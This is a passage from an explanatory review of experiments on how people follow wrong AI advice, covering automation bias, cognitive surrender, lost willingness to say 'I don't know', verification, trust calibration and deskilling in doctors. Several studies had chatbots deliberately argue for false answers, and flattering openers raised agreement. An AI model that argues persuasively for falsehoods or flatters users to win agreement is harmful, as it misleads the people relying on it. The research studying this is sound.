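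Most of the persuasive effect fades. A month after chatting with GPT-4o about politics, participants in the 2025 experiments retained 36% to 42% of the original shift. In the comparison with expert persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again after five to ten months and found that the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, while the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither follow-up shows whether people forget false arguments faster than true ones. True arguments could still have a more lasting effect if people later came across facts that contradicted what the chatbot had told them.

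## How often people follow wrong AI advice

Most people who use an AI are looking for an answer, rather than listening to it argue a case, and they choose whether to use the answer it gives. Psychologists began studying this choice in aircraft cockpits, long before chatbots existed.

### Automation bias

By the 1990s, airliners had computers that monitored the instruments and prompted pilots to act. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues investigated the errors pilots make when they use these prompts as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". Automation bias can cause commission errors, where people follow a wrong prompt without checking it or despite evidence against it, and omission errors, where they miss a problem because the machine didn't flag it.

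Chatbot users can make both commission and omission errors. Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot to check a rental contract. If the tenant refuses to sign because the chatbot wrongly says a clause is illegal, that is a commission error. If the chatbot misses a clause that lets the landlord double the rent, and the tenant signs without noticing it, that is an omission error.

*Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes an experiment with 80 students in a simple flight simulator. The students used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching a map and several gauges. Half also had a computer aid that told them when and how to respond to the map and gauges. The researchers warned these students that the aid could be wrong and told them that the instruments were always right. Over 100 events, the aid gave six wrong instructions and gave none for six other events.

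On average, students followed 3.92 of the aid's six wrong instructions (65%), and only one student followed none. They also missed an average of 2.44 of the six events that the aid didn't mention (41%). Students without the aid missed 0.18 of the same six events (3%).

The students underrated the aid, so too much faith in it doesn't explain this. They guessed that its instructions were right about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%. Students who had the aid also did better overall, responding correctly to 88.7 of the 100 events, compared with 83.7 for those who didn't. They gave about six fewer correct responses on the 12 events where the aid failed, and about 11 more on the other 88.

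Pilots did no better in a more realistic simulator, according to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000). On simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco, the warning system falsely reported an engine fire. The researchers had reminded the pilots beforehand that they could check five other indicators of a fire. Nearly all the pilots shut down the engine anyway, then wrote in a questionnaire that the warning alone wasn't enough to diagnose a fire.

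### Cognitive surrender

Automation bias is a kind of error, so it occurs only when the machine is wrong or silent. Cognitive surrender, as Shaw and Nave (2026) use the term in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, occurs when a person stops reasoning and adopts the AI's answer as their own, even if that answer is correct and does no harm. A pilot who studies the gauges and then wrongly decides that the computer must know better has shown automation bias without surrendering. Shaw and Nave also distinguish surrender from cognitive offloading, in which people hand over part of a task but keep directing the work, as they do with a calculator.

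The three experiments, with 1,372 people, used seven reasoning puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants could choose whether to consult a GPT-4o assistant shown beside each puzzle. Hidden instructions made the assistant give the correct answer about half the time and the tempting wrong one otherwise, with a short explanation either way.

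In the first experiment, 238 people could consult the assistant and 121 worked alone. Those with the assistant consulted it on slightly more than half of the puzzles, and when they did, they followed 92.7% of its correct answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. Their d′, which measures how well people tell right advice from wrong, was about 0.6, twice that of people who saw only the AI's verdict in the used-car experiment. But their threshold for accepting advice was very low (c was about −1.1).

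The 79.8% overstates the AI's influence, because its wrong answers were ones that people often give unaided. Many of those who followed it would have made the same mistake anyway. Accuracy is a better measure of its influence. People working alone got 45.8% of the puzzles right, while people with access to the assistant got 71.0% right when it was correct and 31.5% right when it was wrong. The figures for people with access include puzzles on which they never consulted it. Compared with people working alone, they made about 46% fewer errors when the assistant was correct and gave about 31% fewer correct answers when it was wrong.

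These figures also imply that people did better with the assistant than alone if it was right on more than about 36% of the puzzles, assuming they would have used it the same way whatever its accuracy. Even with an assistant that was wrong half the time, people averaged about 51%, slightly more than those without one.

People with the assistant were too sure of their answers, though. They rated their confidence at 77% on average, compared with 65% for people working alone. Those who happened to get more wrong answers from the assistant weren't significantly less confident.

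Across the three experiments, when people consulted the assistant and it was wrong, they followed it 73.2% of the time. They overrode it and solved the puzzle 19.7% of the time, and overrode it but made a different mistake 7.1% of the time. Shaw and Nave count all of the 73.2% as cognitive surrender, but that would include someone who worked through the puzzle, fell for the tempting answer and then saw the AI agree. The figure therefore measures how often people followed wrong answers, but is much weaker evidence of how little they thought.

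### Time pressure and payment

In the second experiment, some participants had only 30 seconds per puzzle. In the third, some earned $0.20 and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether they had been right. Everyone in these two experiments could use the assistant on every puzzle except one, chosen at random. The table compares accuracy on that puzzle with the accuracy of people who used the assistant at least twice.

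| Condition | Working alone | Frequent users, AI right | Frequent users, AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No time limit | 46.9% | 80.0% | 20.4% |
| 30 seconds per puzzle | 32.6% | 71.3% | 12.1% |
| No payment or feedback | 42.4% | 77.2% | 26.8% |
| Payment and feedback | 64.2% | 84.8% | 40.6% |

The time limit reduced accuracy everywhere, partly because running out of time counted as a wrong answer. It didn't reliably change how well people chose which advice to follow. When the assistant was correct, frequent users with 30 seconds did far better than people working alone with no limit. But people with the time limit overrode wrong advice and solved the puzzle only 6% of the time.

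Payment and feedback led people to override 42.3% of the wrong answers they consulted, up from 20.0%, and to follow 92.2% of the correct ones, up from 87.6%. They became much better at telling right answers from wrong ones (d′ rose from about 0.3 to 1.2), but only slightly warier of the assistant in general (c rose from about −1.0 to −0.8).

They probably did this by working harder on the puzzles, since they also solved many more without help. Feedback may also have helped by showing them that the assistant was often wrong. Shaw and Nave always gave payment and feedback together, so there is no way to tell which mattered more.

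Payment and feedback gave participants reason to be careful, but wrong advice still lowered their accuracy considerably. Across everyone who had both, including those who rarely used the assistant, accuracy was 45.5% when the assistant was wrong, 19 points lower than when they worked alone. For those without payment or feedback, the difference was 12 points. Accuracy had further to fall among those with payment because they could solve more of the puzzles themselves. These comparisons are rough, since each person solved only one puzzle alone.

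### Saying "I don't know"

Sometimes it is best not to answer a question. Suppose two people each know the answers to two of six questions, and both answer those two correctly. The first says "I don't know" to the other four, while the second guesses and gets them all wrong. The second person has made four more errors without getting any more answers right.

Suspending judgement, or declining to answer because one doesn't know enough, is therefore a separate ability from answering correctly. It depends on metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking), especially noticing the limits of one's knowledge.

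*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments, with 3,132 people, that measured how often people follow wrong AI advice. The researchers asked participants six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated *Momo*. People seldom write about such details online, so language models have had little chance to learn them. The model used, Step 3.5 Flash, got nearly every question wrong. Participants could always write "I don't know" or leave the answer blank.

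In the second experiment, people declined to answer 44% of the time without AI and 3% of the time when they could consult it. Across experiments, the rate ranged from 17% to 44% without AI, but with AI it never exceeded 6% unless the researchers paid for accuracy. Among unpaid participants, accuracy fell from 27.5% without AI to 9.2% with it.

In one experiment, people answered questions and rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. Those without AI gave an average rating of 30 and got 28% of the questions right, so their confidence matched their accuracy well. Those with AI gave an average rating of 76 and got 10% right.

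The fall in accuracy means some people replaced a correct answer, or one they would have reached, with the AI's wrong one. Some of those correct answers were probably lucky guesses. The researchers accepted green, brown or blue for the turtle, for example, and people without AI weren't very sure of their answers.

The effect occurred even when people didn't ask for help. In the last experiment, the AI's answer appeared automatically beside each question, much like the AI summaries that search engines now show. Among unpaid participants, the share of responses that were blank or "I don't know" fell from 35% to 1%.

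Marcoccia and colleagues also tested whether money would make people more careful. Paid participants gained 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. When the researchers explained this rule only once, it had no significant effect on how often people declined. In the next experiment they repeated it beside every question, with these results:

| Group | Declined to answer | Right | Wrong |
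|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no payment | 32% | 28% | 40% |
| No AI, payment | 41% | 27% | 32% |
| AI available, no payment | 2% | 11% | 87% |
| AI available, payment | 8% | 16% | 76% |

Payment made people decline more often, by a similar amount with and without AI, although the researchers had predicted a weaker effect with AI. It also led people to consult the AI less, on an average of 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3, and made them somewhat more accurate when AI was available. But at the rates in the table, paid participants with AI would still lose about 36 cents each on average, compared with 3 cents for those without AI.

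The payment rule may explain why money helped so little. Because rewards and penalties were equal, it made sense to answer whenever one was more than 50% sure of being right. In the experiment that measured confidence, paid participants with AI averaged about 74, so most of them would have had no reason to hold back, even from a wrong answer they sincerely believed.

### How often people check in more ordinary searches

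Unlike the two sets of experiments above, *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (Møller, Pierri and colleagues, 2026) gave people an easy way to check the AI's answers. In this study, 917 people answered questions about news and history using YouTube videos up to five minutes long. Some had only the videos, while others also had an AI assistant that could process them. Each person completed three rounds of three questions. For one group, the assistant was helpful for two rounds, then gave plausible wrong answers in the third.

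When people in this group skipped the part of the video with the answer, they were right only about 20% of the time, roughly 30 percentage points below people who skipped it and had no AI. When they watched that part, they scored only 5 to 9 points below people without AI who also watched it. People chose whether to watch, so those who did may have differed in other ways, but seeing the evidence seems to have protected most of them.

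People rarely asked the assistant and then checked its answer against the video. When the assistant was helpful, they did so for 8% of questions about short videos and 10% about long ones. When it was deceptive, they did so for 16% and 14%, so some people became suspicious. Yet average confidence stayed at about 4.5 out of 5 whether the assistant was helpful, deceptive or absent.

Checking was much more common in an experiment that made it part of the task. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions, each with a chatbot's answer already on the screen and a web search button below it. The chatbot was wrong on half the questions. A browser extension, which participants had agreed to install, recorded the sites they visited.

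Of the 199 participants, 82 visited websites other than AI tools for all six questions, and 63 did so for none. Most participants seem to have habitually checked either everything or nothing. They were more likely to check when they thought a question was hard for a chatbot, but no more likely when the chatbot was wrong. Knowing about the extension may have encouraged some of them to check, so people may check less often in everyday use.

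Visiting more websites wasn't associated with higher accuracy either. Yazan and colleagues had chosen questions for which a web search turns up plausible wrong answers. One asked which single man-eating animal has killed the most people. The correct answer is the Champawat tigress, but many pages about deadly animals name the mosquito, which was also the chatbot's wrong answer. Consulting other AI tools was associated with higher accuracy, but the association was clear only when the first chatbot had been right. Checking with a second AI may have helped people confirm correct answers more than it helped them catch wrong ones.

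Half of the participants used a version of the chatbot that included emojis and opened with "Amazing question!" They also had about twice the odds of agreeing with it when it was wrong as participants who used a neutral version.

People may have even less reason to check a chatbot on the website of an airline, hospital or employer, because they can reasonably assume it speaks for the organisation. A tribunal held Air Canada responsible for misleading information from its chatbot, although the correct information was elsewhere on the airline's website. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) found few direct studies of such advisors, so their review, *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, relies mostly on related experiments.

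One paper distinguishes three things that researchers often treat as one: suspecting that an answer may be wrong, checking it, and acting on it. A customer can have doubts but not bother to check, or check and still miss the error. All 18 studies listed in the paper looked at whether people acted on AI output, but by its classification only six looked at checking and two at suspicion. It is therefore still unknown how often customers check what an organisation's chatbot tells them.

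### The objection that the experiments were traps

Researchers chose the questions and error rates in these experiments so that people would see wrong answers. Shaw and Nave had to instruct GPT-4o to get their puzzles wrong. Marcoccia and colleagues selected film details that would make a model hallucinate, but the newer models they tested in July 2026 often answered the questions correctly. Yazan and colleagues had intended to use questions that chatbots had already failed, but current models could answer most of them, so the researchers wrote nearly all the questions themselves.

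This limits what the results say about everyday use, since people who follow most wrong answers are still rarely misled if the AI is rarely wrong. It also makes the participants look more foolish than they were. Marcoccia and colleagues argue that deferring to the AI can't have been sensible because its advice was usually wrong, but the participants didn't know that, and nobody told them during the experiment which answers were right. Someone who had found chatbots reliable on film trivia had a fair reason to believe this one. Møller and colleagues also point out that people trusted their deceptive assistant because it had been helpful at first.

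The objection doesn't apply to the comparison with people working alone. Researchers randomly assigned people to work with or without an AI, and wrong advice made them less accurate than no advice. If people had treated the AI's answer as a suggestion to weigh against what they knew, their accuracy would have fallen less.

Frequent errors can't explain the results from the flight simulator either, because the computer aid failed on only 12 of 100 events. The students knew that it could fail and could see instruments that they knew were accurate, but they still followed most of its wrong instructions. They were also busy with a joystick and had only about ten seconds to respond to each gauge, so in that respect their task was harder than reading a chatbot's answer at leisure.

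Unusual questions are a less convincing explanation for the results on confidence. In Shaw and Nave's experiments, people were about as confident after a wrong answer from the AI as after a correct one, and people's confidence also held steady when the video assistant began to deceive them. Someone who checks only when they feel unsure would therefore miss many of the AI's errors.

Marcoccia and colleagues haven't tested whether people stop saying "I don't know" to the same degree when the AI is usually right. If people do, most of them will be better off, because most of the answers they adopt will be correct. But they will be worse off on questions where the AI is wrong and they would otherwise have said they didn't know.

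## What repeated use does to trust and to unaided judgement

Most experiments on AI advice measure how people treat an assistant they have just started using. With regular use, people could learn how reliable a chatbot is and calibrate their trust in it, but they could also get worse at the tasks they hand over to it. Both can happen to the same person. For example, a driver may know how often her satnav is wrong and still be unable to cross town without it.

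### Learning how far to trust an assistant

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, report four experiments on calibrated trust. Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and rated their confidence in each answer. Many of the questions have a tempting wrong answer. One asked whether the water level in a swimming pool goes up or down when someone in a canoe takes a rock out of the boat and puts it in the pool. (It goes down, but only 19% of students in a trial run got this right.)

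Participants then discussed five of the questions with an AI assistant, usually for a minute or two each, and answered them again. The researchers told the assistant which answer to argue for and allowed it to lie. In the first four conversations, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's original answer. Some participants also got ground-truth feedback, meaning they learned the correct answer after each decision.

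The table shows how often people switched to the assistant's answer on the fifth question.

| Experiment and fifth question | Feedback | Assistant always right before | Half right before | Never right before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: one they were unsure about | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2: one they were unsure about | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3: the right answer they were surest of | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
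| 3: the right answer they were surest of | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 4: one they were sure about, rightly or wrongly | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |

People who got feedback followed an assistant with a good record much more often than one with a bad record, but the record made no clear difference without feedback. The third experiment is the best test of this because the researchers decided at random who got feedback. Participants initially answered the fifth question correctly and were 95% sure of their answer on average. Among those without feedback, an assistant that had been wrong on all four earlier questions still persuaded 48% to abandon their correct answer, compared with 38% for an assistant that had always been right. This difference could be due to chance.

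People without feedback did notice some of the errors. In the first four conversations of the second experiment, when the assistant disagreed with people, 83% switched to its answer if it was always right and 53% if it was always wrong. Participants later estimated that the accurate assistant had made fewer mistakes. But on the fifth question, which they knew less about, they followed both assistants equally. Jones and colleagues suggest that people were sure enough to keep their own answers, but not sure enough to conclude that the assistant was unreliable.

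Even feedback didn't always stop people from relying on the assistant. In the first experiment, 61% of participants adopted its fifth answer after learning four times in a row that it had been wrong. They rated their likelihood of following its advice in real life at only 2.5 out of 7. They relied on it despite this low trust, probably because they had so little idea of the answer themselves.

Feedback also made people more likely to accept a wrong answer after a run of correct ones. In the third experiment, the assistant's fifth answer was always wrong. Among people whose assistant had been right until then, 67% of those with feedback accepted it, compared with 38% of those without. Deferring was reasonable for the people with feedback, because they had just seen the assistant get four answers right, including two on questions where they had been confident and wrong. But calibrating their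 trust to that record couldn't help them detect that the fifth answer was wrong.

Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in AI starts high and that people lose it rather than gain it. In the fourth experiment, the AI won 83% of disagreements in the first conversation, before anyone had seen its record. After four right answers it won 90%, which was not a significant rise. These figures are not fully comparable, because the AI argued for the right answer in most of those first conversations but in only half of the later ones. In the first conversations where the researchers had chosen its side at random, the AI won 74%, and the rise from 74% to 90% is just statistically significant. So a good record probably adds some trust.

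Participants had only five short conversations in one session, and no money depended on their answers. They also had less evidence for judging the assistant than people normally have, because it chose between two plausible options. Earlier research on numerical advice found that people could judge an advisor without feedback, partly because they could recognise terrible estimates, such as dating the US constitution to 1450. Jones and colleagues also picked the first four questions so that each participant's confident answers were wrong half the time, which made it useless to compare the assistant's answers with those the participant felt sure of. People who test a chatbot on a subject they know should learn more than these participants could.

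### AI advisors and human ones

In the fourth experiment, 263 American adults got advice from either GPT-5 or another participant, and all of them got feedback. Over the five conversations, they ended up agreeing with the AI 83% of the time and with the human advisors 65% of the time. These figures include conversations in which the advisor argued for the answer the person already had. In the fifth conversation, the advisor always disagreed. Human advisors with a perfect record persuaded people 51% of the time and those with a mixed record 45%, a difference that could be due to chance. The gap between perfect and mixed records was 35 percentage points for the AI.

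A preference for machines doesn't explain why human advisors got so little credit for having been right. The researchers hadn't said whether the advisor was a human or an AI, and participants with a human advisor could only guess (53% thought it was an AI). They were about as likely to be persuaded whichever they thought it was.

The explanations themselves are a likelier cause. The AI's messages were about four times as long as those of the human advisors, who often didn't understand the side they had been randomly assigned to argue. Even when arguing for the right answer, the human advisors made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for the AI. One advisor wrote that "the helium in the balloon makes it defy gravity". A participant who learned that this advisor had been right could still reasonably doubt the advisor's grasp of physics. The study compared the AI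 with untrained strangers, so it provides little evidence about how people would weigh a chatbot against a doctor or a lawyer.

### When true answers have an advantage

The assistant argued sometimes for the right answer and sometimes for the wrong one, so the experiments also measured truth advantage. Jones and colleagues pooled the conversations in which the assistant's record couldn't distort the comparison. When the assistant disagreed with people, it won 81% of the time when its answer was true and 71% when it was false. This is a d′ of about 0.3, similar to that in the used-car experiment.

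The advantage grew with people's initial confidence in their answer, from about 1 percentage point for those who were 50% confident to about 17 points for those who were 90% confident. Nearly all of the advantage came from people who had been right. As their confidence rose from 50% to 90%, the AI's chance of talking them out of the right answer fell from 82% to 60%. Confident people who had been wrong were persuaded almost as easily as unsure ones. This fits the theory of epistemic vigilance.

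Confidence is a poor guide to accuracy, though. Participants gave only 21% of their original answers with at least 90% confidence, and 45% of those were wrong. People also tend to ask chatbots about things they are unsure of, and in those cases the truth had almost no advantage.

The advantage appeared only in conversation. When the assistant stated an answer without giving reasons, people accepted false answers about as often as true ones (32% against 25%). In conversation, people could object, and the AI abandoned its answer in 8% of the conversations in which it defended a false one, but in only one of the 1,467 in which it defended a true one. Nearly half of these reversals concerned a single puzzle about a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day. When the conversations in which the AI abandoned its answer were excluded, the overall advantage was slightly too small to be statistically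 significant, although the link with confidence remained.

Newer models may be better at defending falsehoods. The first three experiments used GPT-4.5. The fourth used GPT-5, which never gave in during 702 conversations. In the fifth conversation, GPT-5 won 78% of the time with true answers and 63% with false ones, a difference that could be due to chance. The gap was much larger for human advisors, who won 65% of the time with true answers and 33% with false ones. They did worst when they had to defend a false answer after choosing the true one themselves.

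The AI persuaded participants more often when its first message flattered them, though the researchers didn't assign flattery at random. It persuaded people less often if they had a high need for cognition, that is, if they enjoyed effortful thinking.

### Mistakes and deception

Participants who realised that their assistant was unreliable couldn't tell why. After the first experiment, participants rated two explanations on a seven-point scale. Those whose assistant had never been right in the first four conversations gave 5.9 to the true explanation, that someone had instructed it to argue for wrong answers, and 5.7 to the false one, that it had made errors or had incorrect information. Those with the half-right assistant gave both 4.9.

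It is hard to see how they could have done better, since people who are honestly trying to answer these questions also get them wrong. But the two explanations call for different responses. If a shopping assistant makes honest mistakes, its good answers on familiar products are some reason to trust it on similar ones. If the seller has instructed it to promote one brand, it may be accurate about everything else, and that good record makes its false answer about the brand easier to believe.

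### Why feedback is often late or missing

Jones and colleagues told people the right answer within moments, which rarely happens outside a study. People who ask about an unfamiliar subject can't tell for themselves whether the answer is right. Advice about money, diet or careers may take years to prove good or bad, and even then the result depends on many other things. A job applicant who rewrites a CV on a chatbot's advice and hears nothing back can't tell whether to blame the advice, the competition or bad luck. Some questions about history, politics or relationships never get a settled answer.

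The feedback people do get also reveals some errors more readily than others. They notice at once when code won't run, but may never discover a wrong date in an essay. Suppose a chatbot gives someone 100 answers, ten of them wrong, and the person discovers two of the errors. They will think the chatbot is right 98% of the time when it is right 90% of the time, so they may trust it too much even if their trust perfectly matches the record they have seen.

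### What ten minutes of help does

People catch errors partly by working out the answer themselves. Someone who can add fractions can see when a chatbot has added them wrongly, so losing unaided skill could also make people worse at detecting false answers.

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, looked for such a loss in three randomised experiments with 1,222 Americans. In the first, participants solved 12 fraction problems, such as (7/8 − 1/2) × 5/6, either alone or with GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers had given GPT-5 the solutions, so typing "answer?" was enough to get one. The researchers then removed the AI without warning, and everyone tried three more problems alone. The second experiment was similar, and the third used reading comprehension questions. Participants could skip any problem, and wrong answers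 carried no penalty, so the researchers treated skipping as giving up.

| Experiment | Solved alone, after AI help | Solved alone, no AI before | Skipped, after AI help | Skipped, no AI before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

Liu and colleagues point out a flaw in their first experiment. They excluded anyone who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people with AI could pass this test by copying its answers. Together with an attention check, the rule removed 43 of the 163 people without AI and only six of the 191 with it, so the AI group probably kept more people who were weak at fractions. In the second experiment, the researchers screened people with three problems before anyone had AI. The gap in solved problems was then 6 points instead of 17, and the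 gap in skipping was small enough to be due to chance. There is therefore fairly good evidence that people did worse alone, but mixed evidence that they gave up more easily.

Random assignment shows that the session with AI caused the difference, but not which part of the session did. The comparison group spent those minutes practising fractions, so the AI group may have missed this practice rather than lost skill they already had. A third group that spent the time on something unrelated would help separate the two explanations. Missed practice is a less likely explanation for the reading results, because adults can't learn much about reading from five questions. Those participants may have put in less effort once the work became harder, especially as their pay didn't depend on their answers.

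Liu and colleagues suggest two reasons why people might try less. Instant answers may change how long people expect a task to take, so that ordinary work feels slow. People who never struggle alone may also fail to find out what they can do. The experiments didn't test either idea. They also don't show whether the effect lasts until the next day, because the final problems came right after the AI was removed.

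How people used the AI may also matter. In the second experiment, 61% of those with AI said they had mainly asked for answers, and they solved 65% of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as the 77% for people who never had AI. But participants chose how to use the AI. The 12% who said they had ignored it solved 89%, although they had worked alone, just like the people who never had it. They were probably better at fractions or more determined to begin with, and the same may be true of those who asked for hints.

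### A month of checking news with AI

Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, followed 67 people in the United States and the United Kingdom for longer, with three sessions over four weeks. In each session, participants judged whether four news headlines with pictures were real or fake. They then discussed the same items with a GPT-4o chatbot that could search the web, judged them again, and judged new items without the chatbot. The researchers had removed the items that the chatbot got wrong in testing, so its answers were unusually reliable.

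Participants were about 21 percentage points more accurate after discussing an item with the chatbot, but their accuracy on the new items at the end of each session was 15.3 points lower in the last session than in the first. The first-session and last-session measurements both came just after people had used the chatbot, although MIT News' *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news* describes the difference as a drop from before the study started.

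People's accuracy at the start of each session, after two weeks without the study's chatbot, is a better test of lasting loss. It fell by 6.8 points over the month, but the uncertainty range runs from a large loss to a slight gain, so the fall could be chance. Rani and colleagues take the pattern as a sign that people partly recovered between sessions. They suggest that short-term dependence or tiredness after using the chatbot explains at least part of the steeper fall.

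That fall came almost entirely from fake items, on which accuracy dropped by about 26 points over the month. Accuracy on real items hardly changed. Participants were probably getting worse at telling the two apart, because if they had only become readier to believe the news, they should also have recognised more of the real items.

The study had no group without AI, so it can't show that the chatbot caused the decline. Participants may have become bored by the third session, or the last set of fakes may have been harder. According to MIT News, about a quarter of participants felt they were learning to spot fakes, which suggests that people may not notice when their unaided judgement gets worse.

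### Doctors working with and without AI

Endoscopists examine the bowel with a camera and look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports on 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres. In late 2021 the centres introduced an AI system that marks possible growths on the screen, which the doctors then used on some days but not others. In examinations without AI, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients during the three months before the system arrived and in 22.4% during the three months after.

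This is the most worrying result, because the doctors had each done more than 2,000 examinations and finding adenomas helps prevent cancer. But a before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of the AI from that of other changes. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists, and they carried out nearly twice as many examinations as before. The drop remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex, but the researchers couldn't adjust for everything that may have differed. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, adds seasonal variation as another possible cause. The two centres with the highest initial rates also had the largest falls, as one would expect if those rates were partly luck.

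Doctors using the AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a smaller share than they had found without it a few months earlier, although the difference could be due to chance. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues offer another explanation, that doctors had become worse at finding adenomas without AI. If so, trials that compare examinations with and without AI in the same clinic would exaggerate how much AI helps.

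A Norwegian trial found no such loss of unaided skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 examinations before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. They measured how often the doctors found a growth at least 5 millimetres across. For experienced doctors, the rate was 28.3% before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. For less experienced doctors, the rates were 31.9%, 39.5% and 36.3%, but after adjustment for differences between patients, the last rate was hardly better than the first.

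Both studies may be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, when they may have got used to waiting for it to mark something. The Norwegian doctors had stopped using it, so a temporary effect could have worn off. Experienced doctors in Norway also found no more growths with AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it much. The less experienced ones were still learning, and more than a year of practice could have hidden a loss of skill. The Norwegian trial also doesn't rule out a modest loss among experienced doctors, because its margin of error allows a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the one in Poland.

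### Help that may leave people more capable

Some people do better alone after training with AI. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found that endoscopists who had trained with AI detection later scored better on quality measures when working independently than those who had trained conventionally. The AI gives trainees immediate feedback by marking growths they overlooked, so they can look again and see what they missed. But the study included only six endoscopists, so one or two talented doctors could account for the difference. Pedersen and colleagues also describe a three-year study in which doctors' unaided detection held steady after their clinic introduced AI, and doctors who were already good at finding adenomas improved faster. Three years of experience may have helped them as much as the AI did.

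Liu and colleagues cite an experiment by Bastani and colleagues in which high school students who practised mathematics with GPT-4 later did worse without it. A version that guided students through the work reduced the harm but didn't remove it. In the month-long news study, people whose chatbot asked guiding questions were somewhat better at spotting fakes on their own afterwards. But the researchers tested many conversational strategies, and a few would probably have shown such a link by chance.

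## Whether professionals catch AI errors at work

Doctors, lawyers and journalists should be better at catching false answers than most people in the online experiments, who answered questions outside their own field and had little to lose. Professionals know their subjects, and a false answer can harm their patients, clients or careers. But they can still miss errors, because people don't always use what they know. The pilots who shut down a healthy engine in a simulator knew that the warning alone wasn't enough evidence of a fire.

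### Doctors given wrong advice

A 2023 experiment gave an early sign that experience offers only partial protection against AI errors. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes how Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The researchers had made up the AI, so the experiment did not test how radiologists work with a real system.

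Later trials used language models. In 2025, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. The doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictional patients and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations as well as conventional sources. Half saw error-free recommendations, and the other half saw recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

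| | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases |
|---|---|---|
| Score for diagnostic reasoning | 84.9% | 73.3% |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% |

These averages cover all six cases, so they understate the effect of the errors. If both groups did equally well on the three unaltered cases, the doctors given flawed advice averaged about 62% accuracy on the three altered ones. Some of them probably never saw the errors, because only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI steers clinicians wrong*.

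Doctors in the trial did worse with wrong AI advice than with right advice. Because no group worked without AI, some of that gap may come from the help that right advice gave. All the doctors had taken the training, so the results don't show whether the training helped.

Doctors at work have more reason to be careful than these participants did, but they often have less time. The trial's registration, *Automation bias in physician LLM diagnostic reasoning*, lists tiredness during long shifts as something that may lead doctors to accept AI output uncritically, but the trial couldn't test this in a 75-minute session with fictional patients.

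### Having the knowledge and using it

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) gave 46 dermatology doctors from 21 countries 16 multiple-choice questions each. The doctors first answered without help, because a doctor who gives a wrong diagnosis after reading wrong advice may not have known the right one beforehand. For each question, they then saw an answer from a system built on Llama 4 Scout, an open-weight model. The system searched guidelines, textbooks and case reports and cited what it found. The doctors judged whether the cited sources supported the answer and could then change their own. The researchers planted no errors in the system's answers.

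With the AI's advice, doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong. They switched to the AI's answer 64.3% of the time when they were wrong and it was right, and gave up their own answer 35.4% of the time when they were right and it was wrong. This suggests they could tell good advice from bad to some extent, with a d′ of about 0.7, compared with about 0.04 for the people who judged hotel reviews in Schemmer and colleagues' study. The doctors would still have scored higher by accepting all the AI's answers, since the published counts imply that it was right 87.5% of the time.

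Most of the doctors who gave up a right answer had known it, though a few had probably guessed. Doctors who started with the right answer were much more likely to keep it when they judged that none of the cited sources supported the AI's wrong answer (23 of 25 cases) than when they judged that at least one did (8 of 23).

Paying attention to the citations was sensible, since the AI was right on 92.9% of the questions for which most doctors saw a supporting source and on 65.8% of the others. But a source that seemed to support a wrong answer could lead doctors to abandon what they knew. The researchers didn't vary the citations at random, so the cause is uncertain. Doctors who already found an answer convincing may have judged its sources more generously.

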